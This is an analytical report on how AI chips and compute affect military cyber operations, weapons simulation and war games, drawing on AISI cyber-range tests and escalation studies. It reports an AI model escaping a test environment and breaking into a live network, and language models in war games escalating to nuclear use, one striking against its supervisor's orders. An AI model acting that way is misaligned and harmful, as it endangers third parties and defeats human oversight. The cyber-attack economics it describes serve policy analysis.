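The two older ranges were easy targets in several ways. Each attack began with access to the network already gained, no security staff were watching, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

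Zero Energy removed only some of these advantages. It had automated security controls but still no team to respond to alarms. AISI also unintentionally gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though no passwords. The network was smaller than most real ones, with no cloud services and no users, which left the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The test ran without internet access and without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which make the public versions refuse many such requests. Thesis9 reports that AISI nevertheless regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

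Active defence could change the value of compute more than any of the other omissions. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 30% chance of success and a 20% chance of detection, and that detection ends the campaign because the defenders close the way in. The attacker's overall chance of success then can't exceed 60%, whereas an attacker who kept trying without being detected would almost certainly succeed eventually. Five attempts already bring the chance to 58%, so a hundred times as many chips would add only about two percentage points.

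Current agents may be fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of test networks published in June, includes trials under defensive pressure. The agents triggered decoys, left warning signs and gave unstable results across repeated runs. However, the models in those trials predate both Astras, and a model that invents its own tools might also be better at staying hidden. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, which should help to show how easy agents are to detect.

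Some real networks are no better defended than simulated ones. In July 2026 an AI model escaped from a test environment and broke into another organisation's live network, finding previously unknown flaws on the way. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the Hugging Face incident. The break-in was real, but Booz Allen's commentary needs some caution because the company is a defence contractor that wants the United States to spend more on AI for cyber attack and defence.

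### How many chips an intelligence service needs

Sixteen H100s running a model with 70 billion parameters can process just under a billion tokens a day, as estimated earlier. That is enough for about ten attempts a day, at 100 million tokens each. The estimate is crude, because an agent's long records increase the computing needed per token, while reusing stored work from earlier readings reduces it. But it is good enough to show that a service interested in one network doesn't need a large data centre. Ten attempts at the price of Opus 4.6 would cost $850.

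Attacking many networks takes far more computing power. Ten attempts on each of 10,000 networks, or 100,000 attempts in all, would occupy the sixteen chips for about 28 years. A thousand H100s could make them in a little over five months, and ten thousand could do so in 16 days. Speed matters for such a campaign because victims will fix many of the flaws it relies on as they update their software.

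If the agency broke into one network in ten, it would have 1,000 to exploit. Somebody has to decide which break-ins to keep quiet about, which files to take and what risks to run. Software can sort the stolen documents with a modest number of chips, as it can any other documents, but most governments would not let an AI agent judge how a foreign ministry would react to discovering a break-in. An agency with 50 experienced operators would have to assign each of them 20 networks. Past some point, extra chips would mostly add access that nobody uses.

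An agency preparing for war might still want to stockpile access to railways, ports and power stations. Even if the access sits unused for years, it would be valuable on the first day of a conflict, provided the victims haven't found it.

### What states have done

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign, which it blamed on a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Booz Allen describes it as the first large-scale campaign of this kind "conducted almost entirely by AI". Anthropic said the group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few of them, with people stepping in mainly at a handful of important decisions. Claude sometimes gave the attackers passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so they had to check its output.

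The campaign is the best-known case of a state using AI agents for espionage. Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters, so the attackers must have used computing power that Anthropic supplied to its customers, and they needed no accelerators of their own. Controls on chip shipments to China therefore would not have prevented the campaign, though closer checks on customers might have. Using Claude through Anthropic also exposed the group, because the company could see what it was doing and close its accounts. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own chips would avoid that risk, so an intelligence service has a reason to want chips even when it can rent better models.

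Booz Allen adds that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. The attackers' identity and the tools' degree of autonomy are uncertain.

American intelligence has used frontier models as well. In June 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. This account is secondhand and doesn't establish that the model made the agency's operations more successful.

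Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The agency still had its enormous data centres and their chips. It lost the model because of a political decision, much as the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic forced a change of model in its targeting software.

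The evidence on China's armed forces is a purchase request reported by McFaul and Bresnick. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range that could "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models" and that would include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The range's official name, the "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System", suggests that the unit wanted it mainly for training people. McFaul and Bresnick treat the request as proof that China's military is exploring such models for cyber operations, but acknowledge that public documents contain little about its offensive abilities.

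The unit asked for a connection to AI models before they could do much for it. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. If the unit received its range and can swap in newer models, the purchase may be far more useful now than it was then, even without additional chips. McFaul and Bresnick also found a request for a DeepSeek model to support propaganda and "psychological attack", where success is much harder for software to recognise.

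### How far open-weight models lag

The newest American models are closed, so Chinese units that want to run a model on their own chips depend mostly on open-weight models. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Both ends of the range come from GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On tests of individual skills it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber range The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also did worse on The Last Ones than on the shorter tasks, which suggests that open models are weaker at long operations. However, AISI considers the evidence from its cyber ranges weaker because it has so few of them.

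The open models were also much cheaper at list prices. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, against $85 for either version of Opus. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50. For easy, repetitive break-ins, the cheap model therefore gives an attacker with limited chips about 45 times as many successes for the same money, but it doesn't help with steps the model can't solve. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but too rarely to affect the tests much, and anyone who has a model's parameters can usually remove its training to refuse.

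In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index that combines several cyber benchmarks, and finds GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's newest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is closer to its July estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's best public model of June, on three new and better-protected ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

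A lag of about half a year mattered little when models improved slowly. In 2026, it separated models that solved Zero Energy every time from models that could not solve it. The lag is also short enough that a military planning years ahead can expect to have today's frontier abilities well before its next generation of equipment arrives.

### Whether extra compute favours attackers or defenders

Attackers have an advantage because they need only one success and can keep trying until defenders notice. They also benefit from the delay between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet shipped. For six releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each.

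More computing power for defenders would not close that gap. Suppose users take 30 days to install an update, and attackers used to need 20 days to turn the fix into an attack. Users were then exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, users are exposed for 29. Finding and repairing the flaw in an hour instead of a week would not shorten that exposure, because it depends on how quickly people install the update.

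Defenders have the advantage earlier on. The maker of a program has its source code and can search it for flaws before release. It pays for the search once and every user benefits, whereas each attacker must pay for its own. AI companies can also give defenders their best models first. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. Because open-weight models lag behind, defenders have some months to use such access before everyone has comparable models.

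The head start is less useful than it could be. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders find that frontier models refuse their requests, because a defender's search for flaws looks much like an attacker's. OpenAI responded in August with a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but defenders must be vetted to use it, while a spy agency can run an open-weight model without anyone's approval.

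The autumn of 2026 provided a partial test. People began calling October "Black October" because so many critical flaws came to light, including two in PHP, the language behind most websites. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but regards the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. At the end of October, Lambert guessed that more people and resources were going into repairs behind the scenes, and expected the steep rise in known flaws to take a long time to level off. It is too early to say whether attackers or defenders gained more. Some intrusions may also have gone unnoticed, especially those by spies, who try harder than criminals to avoid detection.

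On this evidence, extra compute favours defenders of software whose makers search it thoroughly and can update it automatically, such as a web browser or a large cloud service, and attackers of anything that is updated slowly. That probably includes much military equipment, because a warship's crew can't restart its combat system for an update during an operation, and engineers may have to recertify a weapon after every code change. Such systems are often cut off from the internet, which protects them from an AI agent in a distant data centre, but the contractors, depots and railways that supply them usually are not.

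## Simulating weapons and their physics

The Bureau of Industry and Security bases its case for controlling data-centre chips mostly on their use in weapons design. Designers use programs that solve equations of physics to simulate weapons such as hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Engineers were writing such programs decades before modern AI, and some of the best AI chips run them badly.

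### What engineers simulate

Air behaves in complicated ways at hypersonic speeds, and a flight test usually destroys the vehicle. Engineers therefore simulate a missile to catch design errors before they test it in a wind tunnel or launch it, as Asia Times explains. The simulations calculate factors such as the heat and drag on the missile along its path.

They also simulate radar and infrared signatures. A radar signature is how strongly an object reflects radar, and an infrared signature is how brightly its warm surfaces and exhaust show up on a heat sensor. Aircraft designers try to make both small, and air defenders want to know how an enemy's aircraft will appear on their sensors.

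The United States simulates nuclear warheads mainly to help maintain them. It ended underground nuclear explosions in 1992, so it can't set off a warhead to check whether an ageing part still works. In 1995 it launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep the weapons safe and effective by other means, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads. These include simulation and laboratory experiments. An official at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told AFCEA, an American defence-technology association, that the lab uses a leading supercomputer and a giant laser to help recreate conditions that nuclear weapons experience.

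### Sixteen times the work for cells half as wide

The usual method divides space into small cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as pressure, temperature and velocity. In each short time step, the program calculates what flows between neighbouring cells and updates the numbers. Smaller cells capture finer detail, such as the thin layer of hot air next to a missile's skin.

Halving the width of every cell in a three-dimensional simulation produces eight times as many cells. In the standard methods, the time step must also halve, because the calculation becomes unstable if a pressure wave can cross more than one cell in a step. The program then needs twice as many steps, so it does 16 times as much work in total.

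A simulated cube with 1,000 cells along each side has a billion cells. If each cell needs 1,000 operations per step and the run lasts 100,000 steps, the simulation takes 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 that performs a trillion useful 64-bit operations per second would finish in 28 hours. That rate is only about 3% of the chip's peak, because such programs spend much of their time waiting for memory. With cells half as wide, the same chip would need more than 18 days. Finishing in 28 hours would then take sixteen H100s, even if they lost no time exchanging data.

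A laboratory that doubles its chips can make the cells in a simulation only 16% narrower in the same time. In many programs, halving the cell width cuts the numerical error to a quarter, but near a shock wave, where pressure jumps abruptly, the error typically only halves. Engineers save a great deal of computation by using small cells only where they are needed to resolve the flow.

Extra chips help more when engineers need many runs of a simulation than when they need one very detailed run. Engineers often run an ensemble, which is a set of simulations with slightly different inputs, to see how much the result depends on each input. The runs are independent, so twice as many chips can complete twice as many runs in the same time.

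### Why physics needs more digits than AI

The 16-bit numbers that suit neural networks keep only about three significant digits, while 64-bit numbers keep about sixteen. A simulation may repeatedly add tiny changes to large numbers, and rounding can erase those changes.

Suppose a patch of a missile's skin is at 1,000 degrees and warms by 0.01 degrees each time step. In the standard 16-bit format, the nearest available numbers to 1,000 are 999.5 and 1,000.5, so the computer rounds 1,000.01 back to 1,000. After 100,000 steps the patch should have reached 2,000 degrees, but the program still has it at 1,000. With 64 bits, each step's rounding error is less than a trillionth of a degree.

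Thirty-two bits would be enough for this example, and engineers use 32-bit numbers for parts of many simulations. They keep 64 bits where errors build up over a long run, or where the program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, which leaves only the last few digits.

A program that updates cells from their neighbours also seldom multiplies large matrices, so it can't use the units that give an AI accelerator most of its speed and relies on slower general-purpose units.

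### From the V100 to Rubin

The table gives theoretical peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. They come from Nvidia's data sheets for the V100 (2019), A100 (2020) and H100, and from its specifications, some of them preliminary, for the three newest chips. Where Nvidia counts operations that the chip skips because they involve zeros, the table uses half the advertised figure.

| Chip (year introduced) | 64-bit, general | 64-bit, matrix multiplication | 16-bit, matrix multiplication | 16-bit speed divided by general 64-bit speed |
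|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 7.8 | 7.8 | 125 | 16 |
| A100 (2020) | 9.7 | 19.5 | 312 | 32 |
| H100 (2022) | 34 | 67 | 990 | 29 |
| B200 (2024) | 37 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
| B300 (2025) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 1,800 |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 | 200, emulated | 4,000 | 121 |

The AI speed of Nvidia's chips rose 32-fold over these nine years, while their general 64-bit speed rose about fourfold and has hardly changed since 2022. In the B300, Nvidia gave up nearly all of the 64-bit hardware to make room for AI, so a V100 from 2017 does general 64-bit arithmetic six times as fast as a B300.

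Rubin restores 64-bit speed, but only to about the level of an H100. It is still a better chip for many simulations because its memory delivers 22,000 gigabytes per second, against the H100's 3,350. Programs limited by memory speed will therefore run faster, until arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Los Alamos, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, evidently considers Rubin adequate. In its *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024), the laboratory asked for a machine to support the stockpile programme from 2027, and Nvidia (2026) has announced that the laboratory's next supercomputers will use Rubin.

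The newest AI chips range from very bad to decent for simulating weapons, but the export-control score, total processing performance, doesn't reflect the difference. It counts a chip's best precision, which for the B300 is 4 bits, and gives the B300 about 54,000 and the V100 about 2,000. The B300 is far better for language models, but the V100 is better for weapons physics. The H200, which Washington began to license for China in 2026, has the same arithmetic speeds as the H100, according to Nvidia, so it is among the better chips for both uses.

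### Neural networks that stand in for a simulation

AI chips can help with physics indirectly by running a neural network that imitates the simulation. Engineers run the ordinary simulation program many times, record the inputs and outputs, and train the network to predict the outputs from the inputs. The trained network, called a surrogate model, gives answers almost instantly and works with low-precision arithmetic.

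Producing the examples can take far more computing time than training the network. If the network needs 1,000 examples of the 28-hour run above, sixteen H100s would take about ten weeks to make them. If each prediction then takes a hundredth of a second, one chip could compare a million variants in under three hours. Simulating all of them directly would take the sixteen chips about 200 years.

A surrogate can be badly wrong about a case that differs from its examples, and its answer may look just as plausible. One safeguard is to have a conventional program refine its answer. *CFDNet* (2020), by Obiols-Sales and colleagues, did this for airflow. A network predicted the final velocity, pressure and turbulence, and a conventional solver then refined the prediction. This was 1.9 to 7.4 times as fast as using the solver alone. The refined result had to pass the solver's usual test for a finished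 answer, so the speed did not come from accepting a larger error. The paper tested relatively simple, steady flows, and hypersonic flight is much harder to simulate.

Larger claims about machine learning need some caution. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers that reported machine learning had beaten a standard method on fluid-related equations, and found that 60 had compared it with a weak version of that method.

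The nuclear laboratories report a bigger gain. Simulations of the W93, a planned American warhead, ran 35 times faster after engineers at Sandia National Laboratories updated their model, according to NNSA's *ASC Quarterly Highlights* (2025). But the engineers had introduced AI tools, a new way of dividing the object into cells, and new graphics processors at the same time. NNSA does not separate their effects, so outsiders cannot tell how much the AI contributed. It also does not give the simulations' error.

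The whole modelling job went from six months to six weeks, only about four times faster. Amdahl's law predicts this smaller overall speedup when people still have to build the model, check it and interpret the results. Sandia is trying to speed up that work too. Its engineers can tell an AI agent in plain English to remove small holes and rounded edges from a digital model, a task that now takes seconds instead of hours or days. Running such an agent for a few dozen engineers would require very few chips, but it might save a weapons programme more time than a much larger number of chips used for simulations.

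### Building 64-bit results from 8-bit arithmetic

Another approach keeps the conventional simulation but uses the fast low-precision units to do its 64-bit matrix multiplication. The best-known methods are named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. The first splits each number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results, much as in long multiplication, while the second uses remainders.

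For example, 47 × 36 can be calculated from remainders, without handling large numbers. Dividing 47 and 36 by 11 leaves remainders of 3 and 3, whose product is 9. Dividing them by 13 leaves 8 and 10, whose product, 80, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 13. Dividing them by 17 leaves 13 and 2, whose product, 26, leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 17. The only whole number below 11 × 13 × 17 = 2,431 that leaves remainders of 9, 2 and 9 is 1,692, the right answer. On a chip, the software first scales the 64-bit numbers to large whole numbers, then does this for entire matrices with 12 to 16 divisors.

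The divisors were originally chosen to suit units that multiply 8-bit whole numbers. Nvidia has made those units slower in the B300 and Rubin, so *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) adapts the method to the 8-bit floating-point units that AI programs use.

Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) measured both versions in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. On a B200, multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns ran at 131 trillion operations per second with 16 divisors, against 36 trillion on the chip's own 64-bit hardware, a 3.6-fold gain. On the B300 generation, the floating-point version was 67 times as fast as the native hardware for matrices twice as wide, largely because the native speed was only 1.1 trillion. The emulated speed of 74 trillion was about twice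 the older B200's native speed.

The gain disappears for small matrices. On the B200, emulation with 16 divisors ran at less than a third of native speed for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns. It also has to store its intermediate results, which raised memory use from 37.5 to about 120 gigabytes for the largest matrices tested.

Świrydowicz and colleagues found that with enough divisors, the emulated product stayed close to the native 64-bit one, even for matrices that enormously magnify small errors. They show the difference in graphs and call it acceptable. Nvidia says emulation can match or exceed the accuracy of native arithmetic.

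Świrydowicz and colleagues then found a way to make emulated 64-bit arithmetic lose accuracy. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of a second matrix by the same powers, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native 64-bit arithmetic gave the same answer as before, but emulation was less accurate even with modest powers. Once the powers reached about 2³⁴, or 17 billion, the overall size of the emulated result began to drift. Physics programs often mix very large and very small numbers, so engineers would have to check each program for this problem.

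A more basic limit is that few simulations spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues examined eleven scientific applications and benchmarks, including ones for fluid flow and the movement of neutrons, and only one spent most of its time this way. They conclude that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Eleven programs are a small basis for an estimate about a whole field, and the researchers all work for AMD, which competes with Nvidia and plans to sell a chip with strong 64-bit hardware in 2027. But their reasoning holds regardless, since faster matrix multiplication does little to speed up a program that rarely multiplies matrices.

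Radar signatures may be an exception. One common way to calculate them divides only the object's surface into cells and produces a single huge matrix, which is solved largely by matrix multiplication. A laboratory with B300s could use emulation for this, but it wouldn't need emulation if it had H100s.

### What China's military laboratories have bought or requested

McFaul and Bresnick report that a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Sixteen H100s together peak at about 540 trillion 64-bit operations per second, enough for a useful small machine for calculating radar and infrared signatures. But the laboratory planned to run language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which don't solve the equations for radar waves or heat, though they might write simulation code, set up runs or search through measurements. The request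 is therefore good evidence that the laboratory is interested in signatures, but much weaker evidence that it would use the chips to simulate them.

Another request, in July 2025, was for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest that this could be useful for weapons modelling, among many other things. A classical physics simulation is unlikely, because those usually need 64-bit arithmetic and the H20 is slow at it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* listed the H20 before its release at 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second. At that speed, a server with eight H20s would have less than a quarter of the 64-bit speed of one H100. The unit may have planned to run neural networks, or a simulation that doesn't need 64 bits.

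Older chips suit this purpose better. The PLA unit that sought supercomputer time in July 2024 specified V100s or A100s, which both have respectable 64-bit speeds. Northwestern Polytechnical University rented at least 24 A100s in 2026 for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations, according to Baptista. This is the clearest recent case of a Chinese defence university using restricted AI chips for conventional engineering. The amount of computing was small, since 24 A100s have a lower combined peak speed in general 64-bit calculations than seven H100s, and the university may have been simulating a civilian aircraft.

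The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) described a supercomputer at a PLA-run aerodynamics centre that simulated heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, according to former US officials and Western analysts. Its processors came from the Chinese company Phytium, which designed them with American software and had them made in Taiwan. They were general-purpose processors, so export controls limited to AI accelerators would not have stopped the project.

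The Washington Post later found that resellers had sold American aerodynamics software to the Chinese Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics. Two Chinese military scientists said the academy was instrumental in designing the hypersonic vehicle that China tested in 2021. The newspaper could not establish whether the academy had used the software for that test. If it did, the most valuable American contribution may have been this well-tested software, which would be harder to replace than a particular chip.

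The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons institute, has been on the US trade blacklist since 1997. The Wall Street Journal found that it had still acquired American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, mostly through Chinese resellers, as Data Center Dynamics reports. At least 34 of its research papers over a decade mentioned American chips, and nuclear experts linked at least seven of them to stockpile maintenance. These papers are stronger evidence of use than a purchase request, because the researchers themselves described the hardware. But the chips were Intel Xeon processors and Nvidia GeForce graphics cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*. The Xeons handle 64-bit arithmetic well, but GeForce cards, which Nvidia sells mainly for gaming, do it slowly.

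Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a similar purchase in June 2026. The centre spent 148,500 yuan ($22,000) on GeForce RTX 5090 cards and small DGX Spark desktop computers for a team working on edge computing. That is less than Northwestern Polytechnical paid per H200, and neither product is suited to large 64-bit simulations.

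### El Capitan

Lawrence Livermore provides the best view of how a nuclear weapons laboratory uses enormous computing power. Its El Capitan supercomputer, which AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise built, has more than 44,000 AMD accelerators and a 64-bit peak of about 2.8 exaflops, roughly 5,000 times the peak of sixteen H100s. By the sixteenfold rule, a machine 5,000 times as fast can use cells only about eight times narrower in the same time.

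El Capitan's speed depends heavily on the type of work. It reached 1.742 exaflops on the standard test, which consists largely of matrix multiplication. On a test that uses memory heavily, as everyday scientific programs do, it reached 0.017 exaflops, about 1% as much. On a third test, where the software does most of the arithmetic at low precision and then corrects the answer, it reached 16.7 exaflops. An official who compares countries by the standard test could misjudge the speed of an actual simulation by a factor of 100.

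The laboratory moved El Capitan to classified work at the end of March 2025. NNSA reported that by August the laboratory's scientists had used it for the annual assessment of the American stockpile, completing ensembles of three-dimensional simulations at medium resolution and several single runs at high resolution. Rob Neely, who directs the laboratory's weapons computing programme, said in Nextgov's *Lawrence Livermore’s El Capitan supercomputer is officially fastest in the world* (2024) that such ensembles take hours or days on El Capitan and could take weeks or months on earlier systems. El Capitan is about 20 times as fast as its predecessor, Sierra. That increase allows cells about half as wide, or 20 times as many runs at the old resolution, and Livermore has evidently done some of each.

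NNSA has not published what the extra runs changed. The runs may have settled a doubt about an ageing part or confirmed what the scientists already believed. Either result would be useful to a government that must vouch for its warheads without exploding one, but only settling a doubt would affect the weapons.

### Old weapons, old computers and test data

Warhead designers used to manage with very little computing power. American scientists had developed all the basic warhead designs in today's stockpile by the time testing ended in 1992. The world's fastest computer in June 1993, a machine at Los Alamos, had a peak of 131 billion operations per second, about 1/260 of a single H100's general 64-bit peak. China's Tianhe-1A, which US officials linked to nuclear work, had a peak of 4.7 petaflops, about as much as 140 H100s. Limiting a state to a few hundred modern chips therefore can't stop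 it from gaining a basic capability.

The computer inside a hypersonic weapon can also be modest. Chinese scientists working on one used an Nvidia TX2i, a module that is not under export controls, costs a few hundred dollars and has about a fiftieth of an H100's 32-bit speed, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Chinese scientists rigged a low-cost AI computer chip*. This weakens the claim that the weapons themselves depend on advanced chips, though it doesn't refute the Bureau of Industry and Security's argument that such chips help to design them.

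Comparisons with the past can mislead because earlier designers could correct their crude calculations against real explosions. Simulation has had to take over much of that role. Today's designers may also want a lighter missile, a smaller safety margin or a finished design in two years instead of ten. More compute can help with all of these, though better software often helps as much. NNSA reports that a new version of its software for studying uncertainty needs up to 100 times less computing work in some cases, because it combines a few detailed runs with many that take little compute.

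Measured data eventually limit a simulation's accuracy. A simulation depends on measurements of, for example, how a material behaves under extreme pressure or how turbulent air carries heat, and smaller cells don't improve those measurements. Suppose the cells cause an error of 4% and the uncertain physics causes an independent error of 5%, for a combined error of about 6.4%. Sixteen times more compute might halve the first error, which would lower the total to 5.4%. Another sixteenfold increase would lower it to 5.1%, and no amount of compute would get it below 5%. New measurements come slowly. The latest release of the nuclear data library that the American laboratories use took seven years.

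China can collect more data on hypersonic missiles whenever it is willing to pay for wind-tunnel time and flight tests. Extra chips would let its engineers discard bad designs earlier and fly fewer prototypes. Sixteen H100s cost less than $1 million at Allen's 2025 prices, so avoiding a single test flight would cover their cost many times over.

Chinese scientists have far fewer nuclear test results than American scientists against which to check a warhead simulation. China carried out about 45 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1996, while the United States carried out more than 1,000. More AI chips cannot supply the missing results, but Chinese scientists could use them to work out which uncertainties matter most and choose their laboratory experiments accordingly. With so little test data, they may gain more from this than the Americans do, though they will also find it harder to tell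 when the simulation is wrong.

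## War games and campaign simulation

A war simulation has to represent an enemy's decisions, which equations can't predict the way they predict a missile's flight. Armed forces have long studied such decisions in war games, in which players act as opposing commanders and rules or referees determine the results of their moves. Campaign simulations apply the same idea to weeks or months of fighting, often with a computer playing both sides.

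The effect of extra compute depends on how a war game uses computers. A classical combat simulation follows fixed rules, and extra compute lets analysts run it more often. Agents trained by reinforcement learning develop strategies by playing against each other, and extra compute makes them play better. Language models can play presidents, generals or staff officers, and extra compute lets analysts include more of them and have each one read more and reason for longer.

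### Ten thousand runs of one battle

In a classical simulation, a program moves units across a map. When a missile reaches a ship, the program looks up the probability of a hit and draws a random number to decide the result. Each run gives one possible outcome of the war, which may be a fluke, so analysts repeat the run with new random numbers and count how often each side wins. This method is called Monte Carlo simulation.

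The typical error of the estimated win rate is:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the win rate and n is the number of runs. If a plan wins about half the time, 100 runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points. Halving that to 2.5 points takes 400 runs and therefore four times the compute. The table is based on the assumption that each run takes ten minutes on one processor core.

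| Runs | Standard error | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 17 core-hours |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 67 core-hours |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1,667 core-hours |
| 40,000 | 0.25 points | 6,667 core-hours |

A server with 128 cores could finish 10,000 runs in about 13 hours. It would not normally need AI accelerators, because these programs follow branching rules that suit ordinary processors.

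The extra runs help in comparing similar plans. Suppose one plan really wins 50% of the time and another 52%. With 400 runs of each, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the better plan may well look worse. With 10,000 runs of each, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the better plan nearly always looks better.

Small teams can do this too. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes using AI-assisted coding to repeat a game about military supply. Chretien, a retired US Army simulation officer, had created it as a board game.

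In November 2025 the US Air Force asked companies for war-gaming software that could run as many as 10,000 simulations for every decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. Military Times' *US Air Force wants AI to power high speed wargaming* (2025) describes the same request as one for simulation at up to 10,000 times the speed of real time, which would simulate a day of fighting in about nine seconds. The difference matters for hardware because more processors can always handle more separate runs, but speeding up a single run is harder when each event depends on earlier ones.

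### Agents that learn by playing each other

Training usually starts with two copies of a neural network playing each other with almost random moves, and the software rewards the winner's moves. As the network improves, it becomes a harder opponent for itself. Engineers often keep older versions as opponents so that the network can still beat them.

This can take a lot of compute. The Dota 2 program, for example, would have occupied sixteen H100s for 160 days. But in a military war game, the simulator may need more hardware than the network. A million practice games at ten core-minutes each would take 167,000 core-hours, which is 54 days on the 128-core server or under three days on twenty of them. Better methods also reduce the number of practice games. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (2026), in the newsletter Wargaming Weekly, lists a program that beat top rivals at a war game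 after fewer practice games, partly by planning during play.

An agent trained this way learns to win in the simulator, including by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator lets aircraft refuel anywhere, the agent will probably learn campaigns that rely on this, and more training will make it better at exploiting the error. It may also play badly against strategies it never faced in training. Matches against people are a useful check. Wargaming Weekly reports that American service members were to face AI in a tournament called "Mindgame".

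### Language models as heads of state

The experiment that drew attention to escalation by language models is now mostly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, every copy wrote out its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another language model described the consequences. The language models leading the countries handled both negotiation and planning, whereas Meta's earlier program for the board game Diplomacy used a language model to negotiate but relied on reinforcement learning to plan.

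The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. They scored every action from −2 for reducing tension to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear weapons for about 7% of its actions, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it," while the regular GPT-4 used none.

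Most of the rises between the first and last turns were not statistically significant, and no humans played the same game for comparison. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 follow-up that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Stronger reasoning did not reduce it, and in some runs a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

Rivera and colleagues limited the games to 14 turns because longer ones required too much computing and money. Those constraints have largely disappeared. Their simulations contained 16,800 decisions by national leaders. If each decision took 5,000 tokens, sixteen H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model at 10% of their peak speed would finish them all in about two hours.

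*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer confrontations between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against themselves, 21 games in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They moved at the same time and chose from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and notified only the side whose action it had changed.

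At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever picked one, even when losing.

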